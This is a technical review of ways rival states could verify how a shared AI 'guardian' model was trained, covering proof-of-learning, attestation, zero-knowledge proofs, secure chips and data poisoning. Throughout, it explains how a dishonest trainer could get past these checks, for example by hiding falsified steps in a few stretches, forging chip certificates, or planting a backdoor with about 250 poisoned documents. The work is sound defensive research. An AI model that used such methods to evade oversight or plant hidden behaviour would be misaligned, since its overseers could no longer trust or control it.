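Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that developers log their training as they go. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and notes which batch of data it used at each step. A verifier picks a stretch of the run and loads the checkpoint $W_t$ at its start. It repeats the next $k$ steps with the logged batches and compares its result, $W'_{t+k}$, with the checkpoint that the developer saved at that point:

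$$\lVert W'_{t+k} - W_{t+k} \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The double bars stand for the distance between the two sets of weights, for example the square root of the sum of their squared differences. The verifier accepts the log if every stretch it reruns ends within $\varepsilon$ of the logged checkpoint.

Jia and colleagues had two uses in mind. A company whose model was stolen could show a court the path that led to the weights, which the thief wouldn't have. A company that spread its training over strangers' computers could check that each stranger had done the work. In both cases the cheater wants to save effort, so Jia and colleagues counted a forgery as a success only if it took less computation than honest training. But A would willingly pay for two full training runs, one honest and one biased, if it could use the honest run's log to pass off the biased guardian as honest.

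The weak point is the tolerance $\varepsilon$, which can't be zero because rounding makes even honest replays differ slightly between chips. Suppose honest replays end up about 2 units from the saved checkpoint, so B allows 3. A can then move each checkpoint by up to 3 units in any direction. If A pushes a thousand checkpoints in the same direction, the pushes could add up to 3,000 units, provided later training didn't undo them. A thousand honest errors of 2 units would add up to only about 63, because their directions are random and most of them cancel.

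In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that a dishonest developer could get false logs past the check, and that nobody understands the noise in training well enough to set $\varepsilon$ soundly.

### Tying the record to the data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a harder goal, which it calls proof-of-training-data. The record should be hard to fake even for a trainer willing to spend more than an honest run would cost. A is much closer to this kind of trainer. The paper doesn't claim to reach the goal, but it offers tests that each make cheating harder.

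They begin with the order of the data. A trainer who can choose the random seed and the order afterwards can search for a combination that makes a false record look right. Choi and colleagues therefore compute the seed from the data:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ r\big)$$

Here $H$ produces a cryptographic fingerprint, $\circ$ joins strings end to end, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the documents, and $r$ is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. The seed determines the starting weights and the order in which the documents are used in training. If A changes even a comma in one document, it gets an unrelated seed, so it can't swap a document after the run and still have a consistent record.

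Another test relies on brief memorisation. Just after a model has trained on a document, it predicts that document a little better than similar ones it hasn't seen, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure this as

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen documents} - \text{loss on } d$$

where the loss is the measure of poor predictions that training tries to reduce. Suppose A declares that a certain dispute came up between steps 7,000 and 8,000. If the checkpoint at step 8,000 has a loss of 2.9 on that dispute and 3.0 on unseen ones, $M$ is 0.1. It should be close to zero at step 7,000 and shrink again after step 8,000. If there is no such jump across the documents that A declared for that stretch, A probably invented the checkpoint or left the data out.

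They tested this on a model with 124 million weights, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights. Checking 1% of the documents was enough, and the tests then used 1.3% as much computation as the training itself. They could detect when a trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the data in a stretch of training.

A is more likely to add data than to skip it. B can't test whether the guardian has memorised an unlisted file of rulings, because B doesn't know what the file contains. When Choi and colleagues secretly added some computer code to one stretch of training, the memorisation test found nothing unusual. The weights did move suspiciously far, and replaying the stretch exposed the addition, but they acknowledge that a modest addition in a few stretches would escape both checks. They also say the method can't yet detect hidden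 backdoors.

### Drawing the seed together

The trainer's number $r$ still leaves A about 4.3 billion seeds to choose from, so it could pick one that favours it. The blocs can draw the seed together instead, with a standard technique called commit and reveal:

1. All three blocs sign the manifest.
2. Each bloc secretly picks a long random number and publishes its fingerprint. Nobody can work out the number from the fingerprint, and the bloc can't later present a different number.
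3. Once all three fingerprints are public, the blocs reveal their numbers and check each other's.
4. They compute the seed from the manifest's fingerprint $m$ and the three numbers: $s = H(m \circ r_A \circ r_B \circ r_C)$.

As in the Zcash ceremony, one honest bloc is enough to make the result random. But without the published fingerprints, A could wait for the other two numbers and then try different numbers of its own until one produced a seed it wanted.

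The last bloc to reveal its number learns the seed before the others do, and could withhold its number if it disliked the result. This hardly matters, because A almost certainly can't tell whether a seed favours it without training a guardian with that seed, and it couldn't do that in time if the blocs had to reveal their numbers within an hour.

The blocs need a second draw to decide which parts of A's record B will check. They must hold it after A has committed to the whole record, because otherwise A could limit any cheating to the parts it knew B would not check.

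### How many steps must B check?

Suppose that B checks each step of the run with probability $p$ and that A has falsified $k$ steps. B misses any one false step with probability $1-p$ and misses all of them with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that it checks at least one is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

| False steps | B checks 1% of steps | B checks 5% | B checks 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 37% |
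| 10 | 10% | 40% | 99% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 460 | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The chance of detection doesn't depend on the length of the run. Checking 1% of the steps works well against a trainer who cheats throughout, such as a contractor who skips a tenth of every batch to save money, but poorly against a short intervention. If A needs only ten steps to plant its bias, it has a 90% chance of going undetected, and B would have to repeat more than a third of the run to reduce that to 1%. The experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor suggests that A might not need many steps.

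Even these figures are optimistic. They hold only if A can't predict or influence which steps B will check, the draws are independent, and B always recognises a false step when it repeats one. If B recognises only half of them, its chance of catching 100 false steps at a 1% rate falls from 63% to 39%. The figures also hold only if A gets one attempt. If A could call every failed audit a technical fault and start again, it would get 100 false steps through in fewer than three attempts on average.

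B can check some parts of training more than others. A's choice of disputes and graders matters most in post-training, which may be a small part of the computation. If it is 5%, B could repeat all of it and 1% of the rest with about 6% of the computation of a full repeat. B should probably check the end of pre-training more than the beginning, since Choi and colleagues found that memorisation fades. But some of what a model learns early lasts, so B can't ignore the beginning.

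### A log that A's own machines check

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, let the trainer's machines do the replaying. A program called the attestor runs next to the training software and writes a log. For each training step, the process is as follows:

1. The attestor records a fingerprint of the batch of data. It also records short summaries of the weights and of the optimizer's state, which consists of running averages that the training algorithm keeps.
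2. The training software carries out the step, and the attestor records summaries of the result.
3. The attestor computes a random-looking number from the log so far and a secret. In 1% of cases, this number tells it to run the step again with the declared program and compare the results.
4. It adds a fingerprint of the previous entry and signs the new one with a key that it never uses again. Anyone who later removes or changes an entry breaks the chain.

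A has to hand over the result of each step before anyone knows whether the attestor will repeat it, so A can't falsify only the steps that will go unchecked. The attestor also checks that each step starts from the weights the previous one ended with, so A can't insert a doctored checkpoint between two honestly run steps.

At every step, the attestor multiplies each table of weights $\theta$ by a fixed random table $Q$ with few columns and logs a fingerprint of the product $\theta Q$, because copying all the weights into the log would take far too long. This might shrink a row of 1,000 weights to ten numbers. Many different rows give the same ten numbers, but changing a row without changing those numbers requires altering at least eleven of its weights. B can later apply the same $Q$ to the guardian's weights and look for a match in the log. A match would be good evidence for the fourth claim,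 that the weights in use came from this run.

In this design, the attestor repeats each step on the same chips with the same compiled program, so rounding differences should mostly disappear and B has less need for a generous $\varepsilon$. B can check the log on an ordinary processor instead of a cluster, and A can keep its training method secret. The log also contains fingerprints of short passages of the training text, so B could confirm that the agreed disputes were included.

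Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. Training a 2-billion-weight model split between two chips took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Replaying 1% of the steps caught nearly every change to the data that was large enough to poison a model. However, Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly over the run, which is the easiest pattern for random checks to catch.

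The attestor is the part that should worry B, because it runs on A's computers and contains the secret that makes its signatures trustworthy. Liu and Sharma protect it by obfuscation, which scrambles the program so that its owner can run it but can't extract the secret or change what the program does. They say the software hasn't had a full security audit. They gave it to an AI model, Kimi K3, and asked it to forge a certificate, which it hadn't managed to do after eight hours. The protection is probably good enough for a research leaderboard, which is what Liu and Sharma built, but A's intelligence service would have months to attack it and would only have to succeed once.

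Liu and Sharma's mathematical guarantee is also weaker than the sampling formula suggests. When the attestor repeats a step, it compares the optimizer's full state, but only the summary of the weights and one weight picked at random. If A changed 20 weights in a model with 2 billion and the summary stayed the same, the attestor would notice only if it picked one of those 20, a one in 100 million chance. Liu and Sharma tried to find harmful changes that their summaries would miss in a model with 100 million weights, and the summaries exposed every attempt they report. The system may well be about as good as the formula in practice, but B would be relying on those experiments rather than on a proof.

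I would also be wrong to take their estimate of repeated attempts at face value.

They say a cheat who kept retrying would need about 100 full training runs to get a false one accepted. That is right for a run with about 460 false steps, but a cheat with ten false steps would succeed on the first attempt 90% of the time. The blocs should therefore adopt the rule in Liu and Sharma's proof, which allows one registered attempt per run and counts an abandoned run as a failed one. They should also generate the starting weights from the joint seed, because the log doesn't show where the weights came from.

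### A committee that compares gradients

If B doesn't trust a program on A's machines, it has to replay steps on its own chips, and the rounding problem returns. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by comparing gradients. A gradient is the list of adjustments, one for each weight, calculated from a batch of data. The system is for a customer who pays a contractor to post-train an openly available model.

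Before the job starts, someone runs the declared training on several types of chip and records how much the gradients differ between them. Su and colleagues used ten types. They summarize the differences in a profile of percentiles, such as the values that 50% and 90% of the differences stay below, and multiply the profile by three to leave a margin.

The contractor trains the model, saves a checkpoint every so often (say, every 2,000 steps), and commits to all the checkpoints. After that, a public random draw selects some of the stretches between them. Each committee member replays the selected stretches and computes the gradient twice on the same batch, once with the weights from its own replay and once with the contractor's. If the difference exceeds the profile at any point, the member votes to reject. The majority decides, and a contractor who fails loses a deposit.

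A profile can reveal changes that a single distance hides, because a large change to a few weights hardly affects a total over millions. Su and colleagues tested this by tampering with the training of Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, to change its answers in 100 chosen cases. With no check in place, the tampering worked in 86% of those cases. A memorisation test modelled on the one by Choi and colleagues made no difference. A distance check like the one in proof-of-learning stopped every attempt when it compared the weights after each step, but none when the checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart. The gradient profile stopped every attempt at both intervals.

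In another test without a check, they changed the model's answer in all ten cases they had chosen, while its overall accuracy moved by only 0.024 percentage points. Similarly, the guardian that A would like decides a few disputes differently and otherwise performs as well as an honest one.

Verification added 14.3% to the computation when training only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, with a committee of five replaying 5% of the stretches. This figure excludes the work of measuring the honest differences beforehand. The run had a million steps, divided into 500 stretches of 2,000, and the committee replayed 25 of them. In the sampling formula, $p$ is therefore 5% and $k$ is the number of stretches that contain false steps. If A fits all its cheating into one stretch, there is a 95% chance that the committee won't replay it.

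Su and colleagues rely on the deposit to make up for such low odds. They calculate that about $493 is enough to keep a contractor honest on this job. But if a biased guardian were worth $100 billion to A, and A cheated in one stretch, the same calculation would require a deposit of more than $2 trillion. Disgrace might deter A where a fine couldn't, but B should probably choose its rate of checking on the assumption that nothing will deter A.

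The system also assumes that most of the committee is honest. If each bloc has one vote, A will vote to accept its own work, so B needs C's vote to reject it. The blocs could agree that a single vote to reject stops the guardian's deployment until they have repeated the disputed stretch of training with exact arithmetic. False alarms would rarely force a repeat, since the check wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest stretches in the tests, and usually far fewer.

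Su and colleagues claim to catch only deviations visible in the gradients, and they don't cover attacks on the optimizer's state. Their system also doesn't keep the data private from the committee, so A's objection to sharing its secrets still applies.

### Proving every step without showing it

With a zero-knowledge proof, A could convince B that every training step followed the recipe without revealing the data or weights. A would commit to both and publish a mathematical proof that B could check quickly. B wouldn't need to trust an attestor or a committee, and because the proof covers every step, A couldn't rely on false steps going unchecked.

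It may seem odd that B can check a computation with much less work than it takes to do it. Most of the work in training is multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose A claims that $XY = Z$, where each table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Doing the multiplication again in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion small multiplications. B can instead pick a random list $r$ of 4,096 numbers and check that

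$$X(Yr) = Zr$$

This takes only about 50 million. If any entry of $Z$ is wrong, the two sides will almost always differ. When the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime $q$, the chance that they still agree is at most $1/q$.

This simple check requires B to see the tables. Zero-knowledge systems avoid that by combining related random checks with commitments. A commits to the tables, then answers random questions about them without revealing them. Some functions in a language model are awkward to express as additions and multiplications, so A instead proves that its values for them appear in a public table of correct values.

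The proof takes a long time to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Kaizen system needs about 15 minutes for each training iteration of VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is tiny compared with a frontier language model. At that speed, proving 100,000 iterations would take nearly three years.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews newer systems for language models. One of them takes two to four minutes to prove a single step of fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. It takes this long even for a kind of fine-tuning that uses little compute, in which a small add-on is trained and the other weights are left unchanged.

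Xia and colleagues give several reasons why proving is slow. AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proofs use numbers of about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For one step of fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one chip only because the prover works through the model one layer at a time. The systems they measured first convert the model to whole numbers or fixed-point numbers. A would have to train the guardian in the same arithmetic, or the proof would be about a slightly different model.

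Still, this might be enough for part of the guardian. If the blocs used an add-on to teach it the non-aggression rule in 10,000 steps, A could prove that whole stage in two to four weeks on one chip. B would have very strong evidence that no unlisted rulings went in during those steps, but would need another method to check the pre-training.

### Proving how a checkpoint behaves

Liang and colleagues greatly reduce the computation a proof needs by leaving out the training. In their scheme, zkLLMPoT, A commits to a finished checkpoint before B chooses the test texts. A then proves how well the committed model predicts those texts, or how it scores on another measure that A and B agreed on beforehand. For the operations they timed, the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. B can check it in less than half a second.

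This method would suit the sealed test disputes that the blocs prepare before training. A couldn't adjust the guardian after seeing the disputes, and B could test it without holding the weights. Liang and colleagues call their method a proof of training, but it certifies properties of the checkpoint, not its history. A guardian trained for an extra day on an unlisted file could still pass if the file didn't affect its results on B's test cases. B therefore couldn't use the test to check the third claim, that the run followed the recipe.

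### What frontier scale would require

Frontier models train on many thousands of chips, whereas the largest test by Liu and Sharma used two. Storage is also a problem if a second party is to replay the training. If a model has a trillion weights, and each weight and its optimizer state take up 12 bytes, one checkpoint takes up 12 terabytes. Saving a checkpoint after each of 100,000 steps would take 1.2 million terabytes. Saving one every 1,000 steps would take only 1,200 terabytes, which a state could afford, but the second party would then have to replay 1,000 steps at a time.

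B would need roughly a hundredth of A's computing power to replay 1% of the run while A is training. But B's cluster must still be large enough to hold the model, and the result must not depend on how many chips share the work. The blocs would also have to agree on the arithmetic before training, or they would again have to choose an $\varepsilon$.

Zero-knowledge proofs are much further from practical use. If proving takes 1,000 times as long as training, A would need 250 years to prove a three-month run on the same machines. Liu and Sharma describe *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) as a formal sketch that uses dedicated hardware, so the blocs would have to agree on new equipment before they could start using its approach.

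### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the guardian trains on its own rulings. These don't exist when training starts, so the blocs can't put them in the manifest. Choi and colleagues give this as the reason their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. Liu and Sharma's log could record which rulings and scores went into each update, but it wouldn't show that the guardian wrote those rulings or that the agreed graders gave those scores.

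A would have to log which checkpoint produced each ruling and which random numbers it used. B could then recompute a sample of the rulings and scores. Sampling works better here than for training steps, because A would probably have to falsify many rulings to have much effect. If A falsified 1,000 of a million rulings, B would almost certainly find at least one by checking a random 1% of the million.

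A could also cheat using only genuine rulings, by having the guardian write ten on each dispute and keeping the one that suits A best. All ten would pass B's check. To prevent this, the joint seed and each ruling's place in the sequence should determine the random numbers used to write it, and A should have to explain every ruling it discards.

A zero-knowledge proof would have to cover the writing of the rulings as well as the updates to the weights. One prover that Xia and colleagues list handles up to 174 tokens a minute for a model with 124 million weights. At that rate, if training involved 10 billion tokens, one machine would need about 109 years. They also list a company's claim, from a blog post without peer review, of 53 tokens a second on a single chip for a model with 31 billion weights. If that is true, 1,000 such chips could prove the same 10 billion tokens in just over two days,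 and the weight updates would be the main obstacle.

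## What can the hardware certify about a training run?

A chip can sign a statement about the software and data it used, which is called attestation. This takes far less computation than the zero-knowledge proofs that Xia and colleagues reviewed. The attestation systems described here lengthened training by less than 6% in tests, but they require B to trust whoever made the chip.

### How attestation works

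Attestation depends on a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that other software, including the operating system, can't read or change. Running programs inside one is called confidential computing. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the checks at the end of the process. The whole sequence usually goes like this:

1. The maker puts a secret key into each chip, for example by burning it into microscopic fuses, and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
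2. When the machine starts, a small program built into the chip takes a fingerprint of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it. This is called measured boot.
3. The environment takes a fingerprint of the training software as it loads.
4. B sends a long random number, and the chip signs a report containing the fingerprints and that number.
5. B checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it approved. The random number shows that A isn't reusing an old report.

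The chip doesn't need to store a separate fingerprint for each program. It can keep one running value $m$ and update it whenever a program $p$ loads:

$$m_{\text{new}} = H(m_{\text{old}} \circ H(p))$$

As before, $H$ is a fingerprint and $\circ$ joins strings. If A changes any program in the sequence, the final value will be different.

The report identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless, so B's engineers still have to read the source code. They also have to compile it themselves to know which fingerprint to expect. The attestor that Liu and Sharma protect by scrambling its code could also run in such an environment, where its secret would probably be safer.

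### One certificate for a whole run

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, put the entire training process inside a trusted execution environment. The program takes fingerprints of the data, the settings and the model's design, trains the model, and takes a fingerprint of the finished weights. The chip then signs all of them together:

$$\text{Sign}\big(H(\text{weights}),\, H(\text{design}),\, H(\text{data}),\, H(\text{settings})\big)$$

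The signed report also includes the fingerprint of the training program. Duddu and colleagues tested this only on an ordinary Intel processor, with models of about 12,000 to 15 million weights.

Language models need more data than fits in the protected memory, so the program has to fetch documents from a disk that A controls. A could supply an honest document when the program takes its fingerprint and a doctored one when it trains. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, prevent this by taking the fingerprint of each document $d_i$, together with its number $i$, at the moment of use. They multiply the results:

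$$F = \prod_i h(d_i \circ i) \pmod q$$

where $h$ turns a document into a number and $q$ is a large prime. They chose multiplication because training reads documents in random order. If $q$ were 7 and three documents had the values 3, 5 and 4, the product would be 60, which leaves a remainder of 4 in any order. But this also means that $F$ doesn't record the order. B would have to rely on the certified program and the jointly drawn seed for that.

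The system's certificate for fine-tuning covers both the starting and final weights. The blocs could therefore require that post-training start from the weights that pre-training produced. If A trained the guardian for an extra day on an unlisted file in between, the fingerprints wouldn't match. Unlike sampled replay, certification covers every step, so it would be strong evidence for the third claim if B could trust the chip. However, training on a biased but declared set of example disputes would get an equally valid certificate.

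Chantasantitam and colleagues used an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip. Training a model with 124 million weights took 425 minutes instead of 401 when the data stayed on disk. Fine-tuning models with about 4 to 8 billion weights took at most 2.3% longer. These figures exclude any slowdown from the protected mode itself, because both runs in each comparison used it.

### From one chip to thousands

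NVIDIA's H100 and later Blackwell chips can attest to their own configuration and exchange encrypted data with a protected processor. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing confidential information. However, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), most widely available trusted execution environments are still on ordinary processors, where full-scale training is often impractical.

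Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training on many machines to future work. It is more than a matter of collecting more certificates. In a common arrangement, each of $n$ chips computes a gradient from its own part of the data, and the chips then average their results over the network:

$$\bar g = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \cdots + g_n}{n}$$

When a training run averages gradients across $n$ chips, one rigged chip can shift the average by $\delta$ by adding $n\delta$ to its own gradient. One bad chip among 10,000 can therefore push the weights in any direction. The software could reject unusually large gradients, which would limit each push to roughly one ten-thousandth of a normal update, but the chip could push the same way at every step. The other 9,999 chips would still truthfully certify that they ran the approved program.

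Every chip therefore has to check the others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chips require a certificate from the other chips in their cluster, and encrypt their connections so that nobody can swap a chip later. Ordinary processors need the same checks because they send the AI chips their instructions. B could easily automate the verification of the thousands of reports this would produce, but a single stolen key could let a rigged chip join the cluster.

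*Towards TEE-Certified DP* describes a way to trust fewer chips. A protected processor holds the model and the random numbers, while fast but untrusted chips compute the gradients. The processor then recomputes a random sample of the gradients to check them. This would suit B if few trustworthy AI chips were available. But it brings back the weakness of sampling, since A might need to falsify only a few steps, which the sample could miss.

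### What would states have to build?

Baker and colleagues, who wrote their working paper for RAND, propose six layers of verification for international agreements on AI. Each layer should be able to detect violations independently:

- security features in the AI chips
- network taps, which copy data travelling between chips
- sensors that measure such things as electrical power
- programmes for whistleblowers
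- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

In the first layer, the chips would sign workload certificates, which record how the chips produced a model or an answer. The chips would run only approved system software, and that software would log each job. A simple version already exists. A stronger version must identify which numbers in memory are the model's weights even if A disguises them, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem.

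They also want to stop a state from deleting certificates, which is essential for a ban on secret training because the inspectors must account for every run. B needs less for the guardian, since it can reject any weights that lack a complete chain of certificates. A could train a biased model elsewhere, but the model would be useless to A unless it got onto the servers that decide cases.

Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect that states could get around the technical layers until substantial research has been done, and they give no date for that. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. If a guardian were trained on 10,000 chips, those chips would cost $300 million at the same price, though a new secure design would cost extra.

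Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed verification mechanisms for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they similarly find that the vast majority need years of research before they can be used, but stress that physical inspections can often replace missing technology. They also thought that one kind of device could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips.

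That device is a version of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A separate guarantee processor sits beside each AI chip and monitors or restricts what the chip does, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. *Part III* of a series on flexHEGs (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how rival states could come to trust them. Open-source designs for security chips already exist and might be adapted. The enclosure may have to be developed from scratch, because existing ones might not withstand an attack by a state. Aarne and Petrie believe a basic system could scale up relatively quickly and that very high assurance would take longer, but they don't say how long.

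Progress has been slow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists workload attestation, proof of training and flexHEGs among the mechanisms that need research and development. Limited funding may be part of the reason. Baker and colleagues report grants of $4.1 million for flexHEG research in 2024, enough to buy about 137 of the $30,000 chips.

Researchers have also worked on devices outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a gateway that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current drawn by one NVIDIA H200, including while it trained a model when it was supposed to be in ordinary use. A current sensor might help B notice an extra day of training, but it probably couldn't distinguish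 training on fair example disputes from training on biased ones, because files of the same length take about the same power to process.

### If A's firm makes the chips

All of B's checks depend on the maker's certificate. If the maker is a firm in bloc A, it can forge a report without tampering with any chips. It can create a new key on a laptop, sign a certificate stating that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and use the key to sign a report with any fingerprints A wants. The signatures will pass B's checks. B and C would then be trusting A's chipmaker instead of A's engineers, and A's government can probably order the chipmaker to cooperate.

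The blocs could stop accepting the maker's certificates and keep their own register of keys. Each chip would generate its key in front of engineers from all three blocs. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest revoking the maker's keys so that a chosen verifier can take over approving system software. The blocs' register would prevent the forgery on the laptop, but a hidden circuit in the chip could still leak its key or misreport what it ran.

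Aarne and Petrie propose putting two guarantee processors in each device, each designed and built by a different rival bloc. All data passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one bloc's processor therefore achieves nothing unless the other bloc's processor has a matching one. The part that compares the outputs also needs protection, perhaps from nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. For illustration, they suggest that duplicating the security parts might raise their cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

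This seems better than asking B to find A's backdoor. However, either bloc could stop the device by making its own processor disagree. During training, this would only cause a delay, but once the guardian was deciding cases, a bloc that expected to lose could shut the guardian down.

**Jointly supervised manufacture.** Every bloc would keep someone at the factory, and the machines could be switched to a different design only with an international official's permission. Finished chips would go to randomly chosen laboratories for testing and then to randomly chosen customers. Aarne and Petrie also suggest examining one device in 1,000 closely. They calculate that if 1,000 devices were rigged, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

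A would need far fewer rigged chips to bias a guardian. With ten, the chance of catching one falls to 1%. Random distribution helps, because A can't be sure any of the ten will end up in the guardian's cluster. But the blocs would do better to order a separate batch for the guardian and take apart a large share of it. If they ordered 11,000 chips and destroyed 1,000 at random, they would select at least one of ten rigged chips about 61% of the time. If only one chip were rigged, they would have to order 20,000 and destroy half, at a cost of $300 million, to have an even chance of selecting it.

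In **destructive sampling**, as with the arms-control devices, inspectors who select a rigged chip must still recognise it. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with details a few nanometres across. Inspectors would remove the layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope and compare the circuits with the declared design. They could save time by examining a different layer in each of 100 copies. This comparison would not reveal a backdoor in the declared design that B's engineers had overlooked.

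If B, the verifier, builds the network taps itself, it doesn't have to rely on A's keys. Baker and colleagues estimate that the connections between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so B could keep only samples or fingerprints of the traffic. No one yet knows how to tell from these whether the cluster ran only the declared program. A would want to inspect the taps in case B had built them to spy.

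Taps also conflict with confidential computing, which encrypts the data that B wants to read. A could reveal the encryption keys only to chips that it supervises, or switch off the protected mode during normal operation. Switching it off would give B a working tap but remove some of the security that made the chips' certificates useful.

**Re-computation on the verifier's machines.** B could recompute a sample of the certified steps on a small cluster that it supplies and operates. A would control what leaves the room, to protect its secrets. To escape detection, a false certificate would have to match the weights that B's own chips produce wherever B chooses to check. This is probably B's best response, since it doesn't depend on anything A manufactured. But B would still need the certificates for the steps it doesn't check.

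### The prover owns the building

In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines broke the protections of widely used secure processors. Chantasantitam and colleagues explicitly exclude physical attacks, such as intercepting data on its way to memory or swapping the AI chip. That exclusion may be reasonable for a hospital that rents computers and mainly fears hackers, but A owns the data centre and employs its guards. A can also buy identical chips, practise on them for months and tamper with the guardian's machines only when the method works.

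A might need to extract only one chip's key. With it, A can sign false reports on an unprotected computer, and B can't tell them from real ones. Secure processors have a mixed record even against attackers without physical access. In 2020 a graduate student using a laptop broke an Intel security module, and in 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies. Software updates can fix some flaws, but flaws in the circuits usually last as long as the chip.

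B should therefore care about the building as well as the chips. Cameras, tamper-evident seals, and inspectors from B and C in the room whenever anyone opens a server would all help. The blocs could also put the cluster on territory that none of them controls alone. This would be hard for every data centre covered by a treaty, but the guardian might need only one or two.

### Tying the weights in use to the trained ones

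Attestation is particularly useful for the fourth claim, that the weights in use came from the agreed run. When a server loads the guardian, the server's trusted execution environment takes a fingerprint of the weights. B compares this with the last fingerprint in the chain of training certificates. But a report made at loading doesn't show which model decides a case an hour later, or whether A has sent that case to another server.

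The systems by Duddu and colleagues and by Chantasantitam and colleagues can instead certify each answer:

$$\text{Sign}\big(H(\text{submission}),\, H(\text{weights}),\, H(\text{ruling})\big)$$

If the blocs agree to obey only rulings with a valid signature, bloc A gains nothing by running a different model elsewhere. In one test by Chantasantitam and colleagues, certifying a single answer from a model with 8 billion weights increased the time from about 15 seconds to 43, mostly because the program had to fingerprint the whole model. Certifying a session of 50 answers together added only 11% to the time. Neither delay matters in a dispute that takes weeks to hear.

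The submission must include everything the guardian reads, such as its standing instructions and earlier parts of the hearing. Otherwise, A could leave the weights alone and add a sentence about how to interpret border exercises to the instructions. B therefore needs a copy of the full text to check the fingerprint.

Any update to the model breaks the original match, even one meant to have little effect on the rulings, such as storing the weights with fewer digits so that the model takes less computing power to run. Chantasantitam and colleagues can certify such a conversion, which adds a link to the chain. In their test, certifying the conversion made it take less than 5% longer.

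If an update is trained on new disputes, B and C would have to review the new data and graders as carefully as the original recipe. Another certificate would not be enough, because A might have chosen the disputes to favour itself. Monthly updates would require 120 of these reviews in ten years, and a single careless one would be enough for A to bias the guardian. The blocs should probably update the guardian rarely and require all three signatures each time.

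They also have to prevent A from bringing back an old version. Suppose the blocs discover that the guardian is too lenient about drones and correct it. The earlier weights still have a valid chain of certificates, and B's random number shows only that the report is new. The blocs therefore need a signed record of which version is current, and must reject rulings from any other version.

Updates to the chips' own software cause a different problem. If A's firm announces an urgent security fix, installing it changes the fingerprint of the boot software. B must then either accept code that its engineers haven't had time to read or let the guardian keep deciding cases on machines with a known flaw.

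## Can a complete and honest training record leave the system's objectives unknown?

The guardian could favour A even if the replays, the seals and the certificates all work. B would then have established the first, third and fourth claims, that the specification is the text the blocs agreed, that the run followed only the recipe, and that the weights on the servers came from that run. But A may have hidden the bias in files that it declared, or it may have chosen the random numbers that training starts from. Even if nobody cheated, the guardian may have learned something that nobody meant to teach.

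### 250 documents among millions

The experiment with 250 malicious documents, mentioned earlier, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every model size they tried, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

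Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, there were about 260 million documents. Reviewers who read 100,000 documents chosen at random would have had about a 9% chance of finding any of the 250. They would have noticed gibberish at once, but an article that treats A's border exercises as harmless looks like any other article.

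Souly and colleagues also poisoned a later stage of training, in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the total, and increasing the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the result.

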